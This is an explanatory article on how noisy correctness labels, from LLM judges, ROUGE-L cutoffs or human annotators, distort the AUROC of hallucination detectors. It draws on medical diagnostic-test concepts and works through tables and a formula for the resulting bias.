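# Evaluating hallucination detectors when the correctness labels are themselves noisy

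## How hallucination detectors are tested, and where the labels come from

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent text that is sometimes false. Researchers call false or fabricated answers hallucinations and have built many hallucination detectors to catch them automatically. A detector gives each answer a score, which is higher when the answer is more likely to be hallucinated. A company can use the scores to hold back doubtful answers or send them to a person for checking.

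Testing a detector requires knowing which answers are wrong. Test sets often contain thousands of answers, too many for most research groups to check by hand, so they usually check them with software, such as a second language model or a rule that counts shared words. The software makes mistakes, so a detector can lose marks for disagreeing with a wrong label or gain them for making the same mistake. Medical statisticians have worked on the same problem for decades, because doctors often have to compare a new diagnostic test with an older one that misses some sick patients and wrongly flags healthy ones.

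### The standard test

The usual test begins with a question-answering dataset, in which each question comes with one or more reference answers. TriviaQA, which uses trivia questions, and NQ-Open, which uses real Google searches, are two common ones. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) found that most reference answers in the datasets it examined were only one or two words long. A language model answers every question, and the detector scores every answer without access to the reference. Separately, a label source (whatever decides which answers count as correct) compares each answer with the reference and marks it correct or hallucinated. The researcher then checks whether the answers marked as hallucinated got the higher scores.

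Most papers report the result as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name is forbidding, but the quantity is simple. Pick one hallucinated answer and one correct answer at random. AUROC is the probability that the hallucinated one has the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = P(s_H > s_C) + ½ P(s_H = s_C)

Here s_H is the score of the hallucinated answer and s_C is the score of the correct one. Suppose two hallucinated answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct ones score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. That makes six pairs. The 0.9 is higher than all three correct scores, which adds 3 to the total. The 0.4 is higher than one correct score and ties with another, which adds 1.5 because a tie counts as half. The total is 4.5 out of 6, an AUROC of 0.75. Random scores give 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. Some papers reverse the definition. *Revisiting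 Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) codes correct answers as 1 and measures how often the correct answer has the lower uncertainty, which gives the same number when no scores tie.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the scores are meant as probabilities, their size matters too, and this is usually measured with expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher groups answers with similar stated risk, finds the gap in each group between the average stated risk and the share of answers that are actually hallucinated, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. For example, suppose a detector scores 100 answers. It gives 60 of them a risk of 0.10, and 12 of those (0.20) are hallucinated, a gap of 0.10. It gives the other 40 a risk of 0.75, and 28 of those (0.70) are hallucinated, a gap of 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 ×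 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. Halving every score would raise the ECE to 0.22 without changing the AUROC.

### What the detectors measure

Three families of detector come up again and again.

- **Sequence probability.** A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each a probability. These detectors treat an improbable answer as a risky one. Perplexity, a common variant, averages over the tokens so that an answer does not look risky merely for being long.
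- **Semantic entropy.** The model answers the same question several times, and the detector groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups, −Σ p log p, where p is each group's share. Ten answers that all mean "Paris" give 0; five for Paris and five for Lyon give 0.69.
- **Trained probes.** A small classifier reads the model's internal activations and learns from labelled examples to tell hallucinated answers from correct ones.

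Other methods include asking the model how confident it is. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 detectors on the same answers from the same models, which makes their figures easier to compare than most. On question answering with Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity averaged an AUROC of 0.76, semantic entropy 0.63 and a probe called SAPLMA 0.81. The ranking changes with the task and the model, and all these scores use labels from a single language model, GPT-4o-mini.

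### Where the labels come from

The oldest label sources measure how much an answer overlaps with a reference answer. ROUGE-L, originally a metric for summaries, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, even if other words come between them. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the answer, and recall is its length divided by the length of the reference. The F1 version combines the two into one score between 0 and 1. The researcher then has to choose a threshold below which an answer is labeled hallucinated.

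The choice of threshold matters a great deal when the reference is a single word. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "It is Paris" matches on one word out of three, so its precision is 1/3, its recall is 1 and its F1 is exactly 0.5. The answer "The capital of France is Paris" has an F1 of 0.29. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) collects the rules for labeling an answer correct from well-known detector papers. Qiu and Miikkulainen (2024) require a ROUGE-L above 0.3, Yin and colleagues (2024) at least 0.5, and *INSIDE* (Chao Chen and colleagues, 2024) more than 0.5. "It is Paris" is labeled correct under the first two rules and hallucinated under the third, while the full sentence is labeled hallucinated under all three. A wrong answer can also pass, since "George Bush" scores 0.5 against the reference "George Washington"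 and is labeled correct under the first two rules.

The customary ROUGE-L thresholds do not match the cutoff that agrees best with human labels. Valjakka and colleagues labelled 900 answers by hand and found that the best cutoff lay between 0.03 and 0.07, depending on which model had written the answers. It was lowest for the model with the longest answers. Even at the best cutoff, agreement with the human labels was modest, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.40 and 0.48 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The best cutoff changes with the length of the answers, as Santilli and colleagues also found, so I would not treat 0.05 as the right threshold for everyone or borrow a fixed value from an earlier paper.

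Other papers compare meaning instead of shared words, using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). Duan and colleagues (2024) set the cutoff for sentence similarity at 0.5, and *INSIDE* set it at 0.9. Another option is an entailment model, which estimates the probability that the answer follows from the reference, and 0.5 is a common cutoff. It can be hard to tell which rule a paper used. Valjakka and colleagues report that Qiu and Miikkulainen used a single ROUGE-L threshold of 0.3, but Santilli and colleagues list a range from 0.1 to 1.0.

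Many recent papers have moved to LLM judges, which are language models prompted to decide whether an answer is correct. *DRIFT* (2026), a detector paper, uses GPT-4o as the judge on the grounds that string matching is unreliable. Li and colleagues give their judge the question, the acceptable answers, any known wrong answers and the model's answer, and it classifies the model's answer as correct, a hallucination or an abstention. They describe the labels as consistent and scalable, but do not call them a final judgement of fact.

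Some papers check their judge's labels against human labels. *HALP* (2026), a study of models that read images, had three experts label 200 examples, and GPT-4 matched their consensus on 97% of them. A single agreement figure does not show whether the judge tends to miss hallucinations or to flag correct answers. When hallucinations are rare, a judge can also miss many of them and still have high agreement. If 10% of answers are hallucinated, a judge that misses 30% of the hallucinations and never flags a correct answer is still right about 97% of all answers.

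People can supply all the labels, but this is expensive. Two annotators labelled the answers of 17 models for *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a shared task on hallucination detection, and their agreement had a kappa between 0.94 and 0.98. Valjakka and colleagues report a kappa of 0.81 between their two annotators and say that their human labels contain errors. The definition of a correct answer also varies between label sources. *CrossHallu* (2026) always counts "I don't know" as correct, while Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, count a refusal as a hallucination.

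The source of the labels can change a detector's result a little or a lot. Janiak and colleagues used perplexity to score Mistral-7B's answers to NQ-Open questions. The AUROC was 0.852 against ROUGE-L labels with a threshold of 0.3, but 0.584 against labels from GPT-4o-mini. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) swapped one Claude model for another as the label source, and the AUROC of a probe moved only from 0.910 to 0.923. Two models from the same company may well make the same mistakes, though, so the small difference is weak evidence that either set of labels is right.

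### The medical vocabulary

Medicine has established terms for the parts of this problem. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 209 articles on evaluating a test when the truth is partly or wholly unavailable. The new test being evaluated is called the index test, and it is compared with a reference standard, ideally the best available test for the same disease. A reference standard is called a gold standard if it makes no errors and an imperfect reference standard if it does. The distortion caused by an imperfect reference standard is called reference standard bias.

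*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) gives the example of a study by Ai and colleagues on chest CT scans for COVID-19. CT was the index test, and the reference standard was a single RT-PCR test, which can miss the disease in its early stages. CT flagged 97% of the patients who tested positive by RT-PCR but cleared only 25% of those who tested negative. Ai and colleagues acknowledged that the 25% might be too low, because some of the apparent false alarms may have been infected patients whom RT-PCR had missed.

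The terms of medical testing carry over directly to language models. The answer corresponds to the patient, and hallucination to the disease. The detector is the index test, and the label source is the reference standard, which is nearly always imperfect. Prevalence, the share of people who have the disease, becomes the hallucination rate, the true share of hallucinated answers in the test set. Doctors mostly quote sensitivity and specificity for the index test, but the error rates that matter most here are those of the label source.

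### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and 400 of the answers are hallucinated, a hallucination rate of 0.40. An LLM judge labels them all, with these results:

| | Truly hallucinated | Truly correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags as hallucinated | 360 | 90 | 450 |
| Judge passes as correct | 40 | 510 | 550 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The columns give the judge's error rates. Its sensitivity, the share of truly hallucinated answers it flags, is 360/400 = 0.90. Its specificity, the share of truly correct answers it passes, is 510/600 = 0.85. The rows show how far to trust a given label. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged answers that are truly hallucinated, is 360/450 = 0.80. The negative predictive value (NPV), the share of passed answers that are truly correct, is 510/550 = 0.927.

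Valjakka and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as a judge, with a prompt that asked about factual correctness. Across answers from three models, it missed 47 of 401 hallucinated answers and wrongly flagged 76 of 499 correct ones. That gives a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.85, which are realistic figures for a good judge. Specificity was 0.91 on one model's answers but 0.73 on another's, so error rates measured on one set of answers may not hold for the next.

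PPV and NPV can change even when the judge's error rates stay the same, because they also depend on the hallucination rate. If only 100 of the 1,000 answers were hallucinated, the same judge would flag 90 of them along with 135 of the 900 correct answers. Its PPV would drop to 0.40, so most of its flags would be wrong, and its NPV would rise to 0.987. Hallucination rates differ by at least this much between real test sets. In the human labels of Valjakka and colleagues, the rate was 30% on TriviaQA and 72% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

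The 400 hallucinated and 600 correct answers form 240,000 pairs. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 gives the hallucinated answer the higher score in 192,000 of them, counting ties as half. A researcher who has only the judge's labels cannot compute this AUROC because they cannot see the table's bottom row. They see 450 flagged answers and 550 passed ones, conclude that the hallucination rate is 0.45, and compare the scores of those two groups. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's scores, the resulting AUROC will be below 0.80.

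### Training labels and test labels

Some studies use correctness labels twice, first to train a probe and then to test it. Detectors that need no training still need labelled answers for the test. Wrong training labels change the detector itself. Its true AUROC might be 0.77 where clean labels would have produced 0.80, and a test with perfect labels would reveal the loss. If only the test labels are wrong, the detector's true AUROC is still 0.80, but the researcher reports a different number.

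Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, propose a detector that uses labelled calibration answers to learn how uncertain a model typically is, token by token, when its answers are correct. It then gives a high score to answers with unusually high uncertainty. To test robustness, they flipped up to 50% of the calibration labels at random, repeated this 30 times at each noise level across 80 combinations of model and dataset, and left the test labels unchanged. The median AUROC was 0.6531 with no labels flipped and 0.6530 with half of them flipped. They conclude that noisy labels from an LLM judge will not meaningfully harm the method, but the experiment did not test how errors in the test labels affect the measured AUROC.

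That is plausible as a claim about building the detector, since a version that used no labels also reached an AUROC of 0.6531, so bad labels could do little harm. But the experiment cannot show that 0.653 is the correct AUROC, because a GPT-4.1-nano judge supplied the test labels at every noise level, including zero. If the judge's mistakes lower the measured AUROC by five points, they lower it by about that much at every noise level, so the results look just as flat.

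Random flips are also a mild form of training noise. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) built TRIVIA+, a benchmark with human-verified test labels, drawn from up to six annotations per answer, and four sets of deliberately noisy training labels. Noise that depended on the content of the answer hurt the detectors significantly, unlike random noise. Because the test labels were human-verified and stayed fixed, a drop in score means that the detector got worse. Studying test-label errors requires keeping the detector's scores fixed and changing only the test labels, as in the perplexity comparison by Janiak and colleagues.

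## Deciding what counts as a hallucination

To count a judge's mistakes, researchers must first decide what the right labels are. Two people can agree on every fact about an answer and still disagree about whether it is a hallucination, because they define the word differently. A judge applying one definition will look unreliable to a researcher using the other.

Medical researchers use the term "target condition" for whatever a test is meant to detect. The choice of target can decide whether a result counts as an error. Before removing a lower wisdom tooth, for example, dentists look for X-ray signs that the operation might injure a nerve in the jaw. The studies in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Panoramic Radiographic Signs for Predicting Inferior Alveolar Nerve Injury* compare such signs with three things: a nerve that the surgeon could see during the operation, a tooth that touched the nerve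 canal on a CT scan, and a nerve injury afterwards. A tooth can touch the canal without the nerve being injured, so the same sign can be a correct finding in one study and a false alarm in another.

Fierenz, Akacha and colleagues (2025), in *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, set a useful requirement for defining a target condition: someone who knew everything about a patient should be able to say whether the patient has it. Defining hallucination as "false or fabricated text" fails this requirement, because someone who knew every fact in the world still could not use the definition to label "I don't know", or a correct answer with one wrong date.

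### Faithfulness and correctness

Valjakka and colleagues distinguish two definitions of hallucination, both of which treat an answer as a set of separate claims. Under reference faithfulness, an answer is hallucinated if it makes at least one claim that the reference answer does not support. Under factual correctness, an answer is hallucinated if at least one claim contradicts the reference or gives a specific, checkable detail that is false, such as a name or a date.

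Suppose the question is "Who wrote Frankenstein?" and the reference answer is "Mary Shelley".

| Answer | Under faithfulness | Under correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Mary Shelley. | Not hallucinated | Not hallucinated |
| Mary Shelley, who published it in 1818. | Hallucinated | Not hallucinated |
| Mary Shelley, who published it in 1835. | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| Percy Shelley. | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |

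The definitions disagree only about the answer that gives the correct date. The novel did appear in 1818, but a two-word reference cannot support that claim.

If the reference is accurate, it never supports a false claim, so every answer that is hallucinated under correctness is also hallucinated under faithfulness. The two definitions disagree only on correct answers that add something to the reference. A judge that applied faithfulness perfectly would therefore have a sensitivity of 1 when measured against correctness. Its specificity would be the share of correct answers that add nothing to the reference, which can be very small when references are one or two words long and models often elaborate.

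Faithfulness is often the right target when the model works from a document. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract does not want facts from elsewhere, even true ones. Chen and colleagues supplied a source text with every question in TRIVIA+, and their annotators labelled each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. Both "contradicted" and "not mentioned" sentences counted as unfaithful. That is reasonable when the source text is thousands of characters long, but not when the reference is a short answer such as "Mary Shelley", which is not meant to contain everything true about the subject.

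Many detector papers use faithfulness as their criterion without naming it. Valjakka and colleagues put the usual ROUGE-L and embedding rules in this group because they compare an answer only with the reference. They also include the method of Farquhar and colleagues (2024), who tested semantic entropy on sentence-length answers by asking GPT-4 whether each answer meant the same as the expected one. The name of a criterion can also mislead. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) includes a judge prompt for "factual correctness" that also deducts points for omissions, even when the answer is true. *HalluScan* (2026) has a judge assess factual accuracy and faithfulness together and turns the result into a single score.

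### Testing the two definitions

Valjakka and colleagues used their 900 hand-labelled answers to measure how much the choice matters. Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B each answered the same 300 questions, drawn in roughly equal numbers from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. One annotator labelled every answer for factual correctness, starting from the reference answer and consulting outside sources when that did not settle a claim. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed on 271 (kappa = 0.81).

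Seven language models then judged the same answers under different prompts. The faithfulness prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicted or did not support, and it barred the use of outside knowledge. Under the correctness prompt, details missing from the reference did not count as contradictions, and true additions did not count as hallucinations.

For GPT-5-mini, the main judge in the study, the difference was largest on Mistral-7B's answers. With the faithfulness prompt, it made 117 false positives (correct answers flagged as hallucinated) and 2 false negatives (hallucinated answers passed as correct). With the correctness prompt, it made 32 false positives and 24 false negatives. It missed more hallucinations, but its total errors fell from 119 to 56 out of 300, and kappa rose from 0.194 to 0.626. A longer version of the correctness prompt, with extra rules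 for edge cases, did not consistently improve the results further.

More capable judges did not solve the problem. With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 381 of the 499 correct answers, including 144 of the 147 from Mistral-7B, and missed only 4 of the 401 hallucinated ones. Claude Opus 4.7, with the same prompt, flagged 84 correct answers and missed 43 hallucinated ones. The two judges were much closer with the correctness prompt. GPT-5.4 flagged 76 correct answers and missed 47 hallucinated ones, as noted earlier, while Claude flagged 54 and missed 58.

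GPT-5.4 followed its prompt, which told it to flag unsupported claims, so its lower agreement with the human labels does not make it the worse judge. Claude's labels were closer to the human ones because it did not apply that instruction strictly, which would be a fault if the researcher had wanted faithfulness labels. The study does not explain why the two models behaved differently, and a researcher using only one of them could not have predicted from its general ability how that model would behave.

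A weak judge can mislabel answers even when the definition is clear. All seven models applied the correctness rule properly to six simple test cases. But with the correctness prompt, Llama-3-8B missed 117 of the 153 hallucinations in Mistral-7B's real answers.

The older label sources also each erred mostly in one direction. At the usual cutoff of 0.5, the entailment model flagged 468 of the 499 correct answers and missed 6 hallucinated ones, roughly as expected from the argument about perfect faithfulness. ROUGE-L had the opposite problem, missing 197 of the 401 hallucinated answers and flagging 48 correct ones, even with the best cutoff for each model's answers. A cutoff low enough to pass a long correct answer will also pass a wrong answer that shares a few words with the reference.

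The correctness prompt differed from the faithfulness prompt in layout as well as definition, since it included explicit rules and a decision tree. To separate the two effects, Valjakka and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini on all 900 answers using a short and a structured prompt for each definition. Under correctness, kappa with the human labels was 0.714 for the short prompt and 0.739 for the structured one. Under faithfulness, it was 0.409 and 0.305, respectively. The definition affected agreement more than the layout did, and more detailed instructions for the wrong definition lowered agreement.

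They also tested whether added details triggered the false positives. GPT-5.6 Sol took 140 answers that both annotators had passed and deleted everything except the core answer, without adding or rewriting a word. People checked the shortened versions and rejected two, leaving 138. Average length fell from 48 words to 16. With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini flagged 73 of the original answers but only 32 of the shortened ones. Elaboration therefore explains a large part of the problem, but not all of it, because 28 of the 73 answers stayed flagged after the cut.

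Some of the gain from the correctness prompt was expected because the prompt repeats the rules that the human annotators followed. Annotators judging faithfulness might well have agreed more with the faithfulness prompt, but that comparison is left for future work. The study also covers only English questions with short references and three fairly small answering models. The main labels come from one person, and the annotators did not record how often they needed outside sources. A length limit cut off 258 of the answers, and nearly all the judges agreed less with the annotator on those. These limits make the exact error rates uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain a difference of 305 false positives between two prompts given to GPT-5.4.

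### The same judge on different models' answers

As noted earlier, GPT-5.4's specificity depended on which model had written the answers. The study's error counts and hallucination rates show that the same was true of GPT-5-mini:

| Answers from | Prompt | Hallucinated answers missed | Correct answers flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Faithfulness | 3 of 134 | 70 of 166 | 0.978 | 0.578 |
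| Llama-3-8B | Correctness | 21 of 134 | 15 of 166 | 0.843 | 0.910 |
| Mistral-7B | Faithfulness | 2 of 153 | 117 of 147 | 0.987 | 0.204 |
| Mistral-7B | Correctness | 24 of 153 | 32 of 147 | 0.843 | 0.782 |

With the correctness prompt, the judge caught the same share of hallucinations from both models, but it flagged correct answers from Mistral-7B more than twice as often as those from the other model. The gap in specificity is about three times its standard error if the answers are treated as independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

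The gap also distorts comparisons between the two models. By the human labels, 44.7% of Llama-3-8B's answers and 51.0% of Mistral-7B's were hallucinated, a difference of about 6 points. GPT-5-mini flagged 42.7% and 53.7%, which makes the difference look like 11 points.

Doctors call this problem the spectrum effect, meaning that a test's sensitivity and specificity can change with the patients who take it. A test's positive likelihood ratio is its sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* reports that an exercise test for heart disease had a ratio of 17.0 in patients with lower blood pressure and 3.8 in those with higher blood pressure. GPT-5-mini with the correctness prompt has a ratio of 9.3 on Llama-3-8B's answers and 3.9 on Mistral-7B's.

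*Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* points out that a medical test's specificity often varies because patients without the disease have other conditions that affect the test. Added detail in correct answers may affect a hallucination detector in a similar way. Mistral-7B tended to write longer answers, and length may also affect the detector's score.

### Refusals, partly correct answers and faulty references

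A refusal contains no claim to check, so researchers have to decide how to label it. Valjakka and colleagues count "I am not sure" as not hallucinated, and *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, does the same for cautious answers. Janiak and colleagues instead count refusals as hallucinations.

Fierenz and colleagues illustrate a similar choice in medicine with an invented study of CT scans for lung cancer, in which 24 of 40 patients with cancer cough during the scan. The scan's sensitivity is 90% if every cough counts as a positive result, 30% if every cough counts as negative, and 70% if the radiologist reads the blurred images anyway. The parallel is loose, because coughing disturbs the index test while a refusal is a property of the answer itself, but the rule for counting refusals affects the result just as much.

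Suppose a model gives 600 correct answers, 300 hallucinated ones and 100 refusals. Detectors A and B both have an AUROC of 0.80 on the 900 responses that aren't refusals. A scores the refusals above all other responses, while B scores them below, as semantic entropy would if the model refused in the same way every time.

| Rule for refusals | Hallucination rate | AUROC of A | AUROC of B |
|---|---|---|---|
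| Count as hallucinated | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Count as correct | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Leave out | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Either detector can win, or they can tie, depending on the rule for what counts as a hallucination, even when everyone agrees on the facts. A researcher who sees the scores before choosing the rule can therefore determine which detector wins.

Partly correct answers raise the same difficulty. Valjakka and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated if it contains a single false detail, even when the main answer is right. Annotators for *HalluScore* label such an answer as not hallucinated but mark the false passage. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) labels each claim separately and records whether it answers the question or only adds related information. If the question is whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, "generally free of charge"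 is a main claim, and a remark about hospital fees is a side claim. Researchers can use these labels to report errors in the main answer separately from errors in the details.

The same benchmark judges each claim as of a stated date, because "Alice is the CEO of Company X" may be true in January and false in June. Any reference answer that names an office-holder or a record can go out of date.

Other reference answers were wrong from the start. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) reports that one author checked 50 TriviaQA questions against online sources and found three wrong reference answers and two incomplete ones. The sample deliberately included equal numbers of correctly and incorrectly answered questions, so the 6% rate of wrong references is not an estimate for the whole dataset. Still, any judge that trusts a wrong reference will mark a truthful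 answer as incorrect.

These mistakes can last for years, because benchmark makers rarely revise labels after release and later benchmarks copy the same labels. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) looks for questions on which stronger models appear to do worse than weaker ones, a sign that the answer key may be at fault. Of the questions this method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest.

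Researchers then need a rule for handling the faulty questions they find, because repairing only the references that lower a favoured detector's score would bias the comparison. *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025) offers a workable rule. The study reviewed the original reference answers together with the answers that models had proposed, sorted them into matches, non-matches and debatable cases, and removed the debatable answers from both the answer key and the models' output before scoring.

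### Why more labels do not help

Random labelling mistakes don't depend on an answer's content, and averaging repeated labels can remove many of them. But a judge with the wrong definition of hallucination keeps flagging the same kind of answer. When Valjakka and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini twice with the faithfulness prompt, it made 255 false positives the first time and 266 the second.

A larger test set does not correct biased labels either. With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini labeled 89% of Mistral-7B's answers as hallucinations, compared with 51% in the human labels. With 300 answers, the margin of error on the 89% is about 3.5 points. With 30,000 similar answers, it would shrink to about 0.35 points, but the estimate would still be 38 points too high.

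Adding more judges can make the labels less accurate. Of Mistral-7B's 147 correct answers, GPT-5-mini flagged 117 and GPT-5.4 flagged 144 with the faithfulness prompt, and the entailment model flagged 138. No matter how these errors overlap, a majority vote of the three would flag at least 126 of the correct answers, more than GPT-5-mini flagged alone. The three would also agree most of the time, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that they were right. Latent class models have the same weakness. They assume that all the tests measure the same underlying condition, as *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* explains, but agreement among the tests doesn't show that this condition is the intended one.

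A small set of human labels can reveal the problem, but only if the annotators use the intended definition. If they also mark "published it in 1818" as a hallucination because the reference does not mention the date, their labels will match the judge's and make its mistake look correct.

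## How random label errors change AUROC

Even a judge that applies the intended definition makes some mistakes. The simplest to analyse are score-independent errors, which don't depend on the detector's score once the answer's true class is fixed. The judge may miss hallucinations more often than it flags correct answers, but the hallucinations it misses must have the same distribution of scores as the ones it catches.

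Random label errors pull the observed AUROC towards 0.5, even in a large test set, although they favour neither high scores nor low ones. The size of this effect depends on how common hallucinations are and how good the judge is.

### Deriving the formula

In the earlier worked example, 400 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated, and the judge flags 450 answers and passes 550. A researcher who trusts these labels computes AUROC over all 450 × 550 = 247,500 pairs of one flagged and one passed answer. These pairs fall into four kinds, depending on whether each answer is actually hallucinated. In the table, A is the detector's true AUROC, and ties count as half a win.

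| Flagged answer is truly | Passed answer is truly | Number of pairs | Share of all pairs | Chance that the flagged answer scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | Correct | 360 × 510 = 183,600 | PPV × NPV = 0.742 | A |
| Hallucinated | Hallucinated | 360 × 40 = 14,400 | PPV × (1 − NPV) = 0.058 | ½ |
| Correct | Correct | 90 × 510 = 45,900 | (1 − PPV) × NPV = 0.185 | ½ |
| Correct | Hallucinated | 90 × 40 = 3,600 | (1 − PPV) × (1 − NPV) = 0.015 | 1 − A |

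When both labels are right, the flagged answer has the higher score with probability A, as it would with perfect labels. This assumes that the 360 hallucinated answers the judge caught have the same distribution of scores as all 400, and that the 510 correct answers it passed have the same distribution as all 600. When only one label is wrong, both answers belong to the same true class, so each is equally likely to have the higher score and the pair contributes one half, however good the detector is. When both labels are wrong, the flagged answer is the correct one and the passed answer is the hallucinated one, so the flagged answer has the higher score with probability 1 − A.

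For a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80, the wins add up to 146,880 + 7,200 + 22,950 + 720 = 177,750. Dividing by 247,500 gives an observed AUROC of 0.718.

To get the general formula, write A as 0.5 + d, where d is the detector's lead over random scoring. The four shares add up to 1, so the halves add up to 0.5. Only the pairs with two right labels or two wrong ones contain d, and together they contribute d × [PPV × NPV − (1 − PPV) × (1 − NPV)]. The square bracket multiplies out to PPV + NPV − 1, which gives:

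observed AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (PPV + NPV − 1)

In the example, PPV + NPV − 1 is 0.80 + 0.927 − 1 = 0.727, so the detector's measured AUROC exceeds 0.5 by about 73% as much as it would with perfect labels. With perfect labels, the factor is 1. A detector that scores at random has an AUROC of 0.5 however noisy the labels are.

The formula comes from research on training classifiers with unreliable labels. In *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) used the balanced error, the average of a classifier's false positive and false negative rates. They proved that label errors shrink its distance from 0.5 by the same factor at every threshold, then wrote AUROC as an average over thresholds to get the formula. They credit Blum and Mitchell (1998) with the balanced-error result for randomly flipped labels.

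*Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Jain, White and Radivojac, 2017) derives the same formula by integrating the ROC curve. One of its motivating cases is molecular biology, where an experiment can show that a protein has some activity, but a failed experiment does not show that the protein lacks that activity. Some apparent negatives are therefore undiscovered positives. *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same four kinds of pairs as the table above.

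Most of this research is about training rather than testing. The observed AUROC is a linear function of the true one, so the same model maximises both, and it can be found without knowing the error rates. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) extends the argument to a family of smoother training objectives. Reporting a detector's AUROC is harder, because finding the best detector does not establish what its true AUROC is.

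### The same judge at different hallucination rates

AUROC is useful for unbalanced test sets because, with perfect labels, it does not depend on how common hallucinations are. When the labels contain errors, the measured AUROC varies with the hallucination rate because the labels' PPV and NPV do.

Let r be the true hallucination rate, q the share of answers that the judge flags, and J the judge's sensitivity + specificity − 1 (a quantity that medical statisticians call Youden's index). PPV is r × sensitivity / q. The share of passed answers that are really hallucinated, 1 − NPV, is r × (1 − sensitivity) / (1 − q). Subtracting the second expression from the first and simplifying gives:

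PPV + NPV − 1 = J × r(1 − r) / (q(1 − q))

In the worked example, J is 0.75, r is 0.40 and q is 0.45, so the factor is 0.75 × 0.24 / 0.2475 = 0.727, as before. In the next table, the judge (sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.85) and the detector (true AUROC 0.80) stay fixed, and only the hallucination rate changes.

| Hallucination rate | Share flagged | PPV | NPV | Factor | Observed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
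| 5% | 0.188 | 0.24 | 0.994 | 0.234 | 0.570 |
| 10% | 0.225 | 0.40 | 0.987 | 0.387 | 0.616 |
| 20% | 0.300 | 0.60 | 0.971 | 0.571 | 0.671 |
| 40% | 0.450 | 0.80 | 0.927 | 0.727 | 0.718 |
| 60% | 0.600 | 0.90 | 0.850 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| 80% | 0.750 | 0.96 | 0.680 | 0.640 | 0.692 |
| 90% | 0.825 | 0.98 | 0.486 | 0.468 | 0.640 |

The detector's observed AUROC is 0.718 when 40% of answers are hallucinated but only 0.616 when 10% are, because most of the judge's flags are wrong at the lower rate. With this judge, the observed AUROC peaks at about 0.726, when about 54% of answers are hallucinated, so it stays below the true value of 0.80 at every hallucination rate.

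When hallucinations are rare, wrongly flagging correct answers distorts AUROC far more than missing hallucinations does. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated, a detector's true AUROC is 0.80, and two judges each mislabel 30 answers. The first judge misses 30 hallucinations but flags no correct answers, so its PPV is 1, its NPV is 0.968, and the detector's measured AUROC is 0.790. The second catches every hallucination but flags 30 correct answers, so its PPV is 0.769, its NPV is 1, and the measured AUROC is 0.731. When hallucinations are very common, missing them distorts AUROC more than wrongly flagging correct answers does.

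This makes it unsafe to compare a detector's AUROC across datasets or language models, even when one judge with constant sensitivity and specificity labelled all the answers. Apparent hallucination rates can differ widely within one study. Ielanskyi and colleagues used labels averaged over several LLM judges and counted about 4% of Qwen2.5-32B's answers as incorrect on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and 46% of Llama-3-8B's on CoQA, a conversational question-answering dataset.

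Suppose two such test sets have true hallucination rates of 5% and 45%, and a very good judge, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98, labels both. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 on each would have a measured AUROC of 0.713 on the first and 0.780 on the second. Better language models usually hallucinate less, so a detector's measured AUROC can fall as the models improve, even if the detector ranks their answers just as well.

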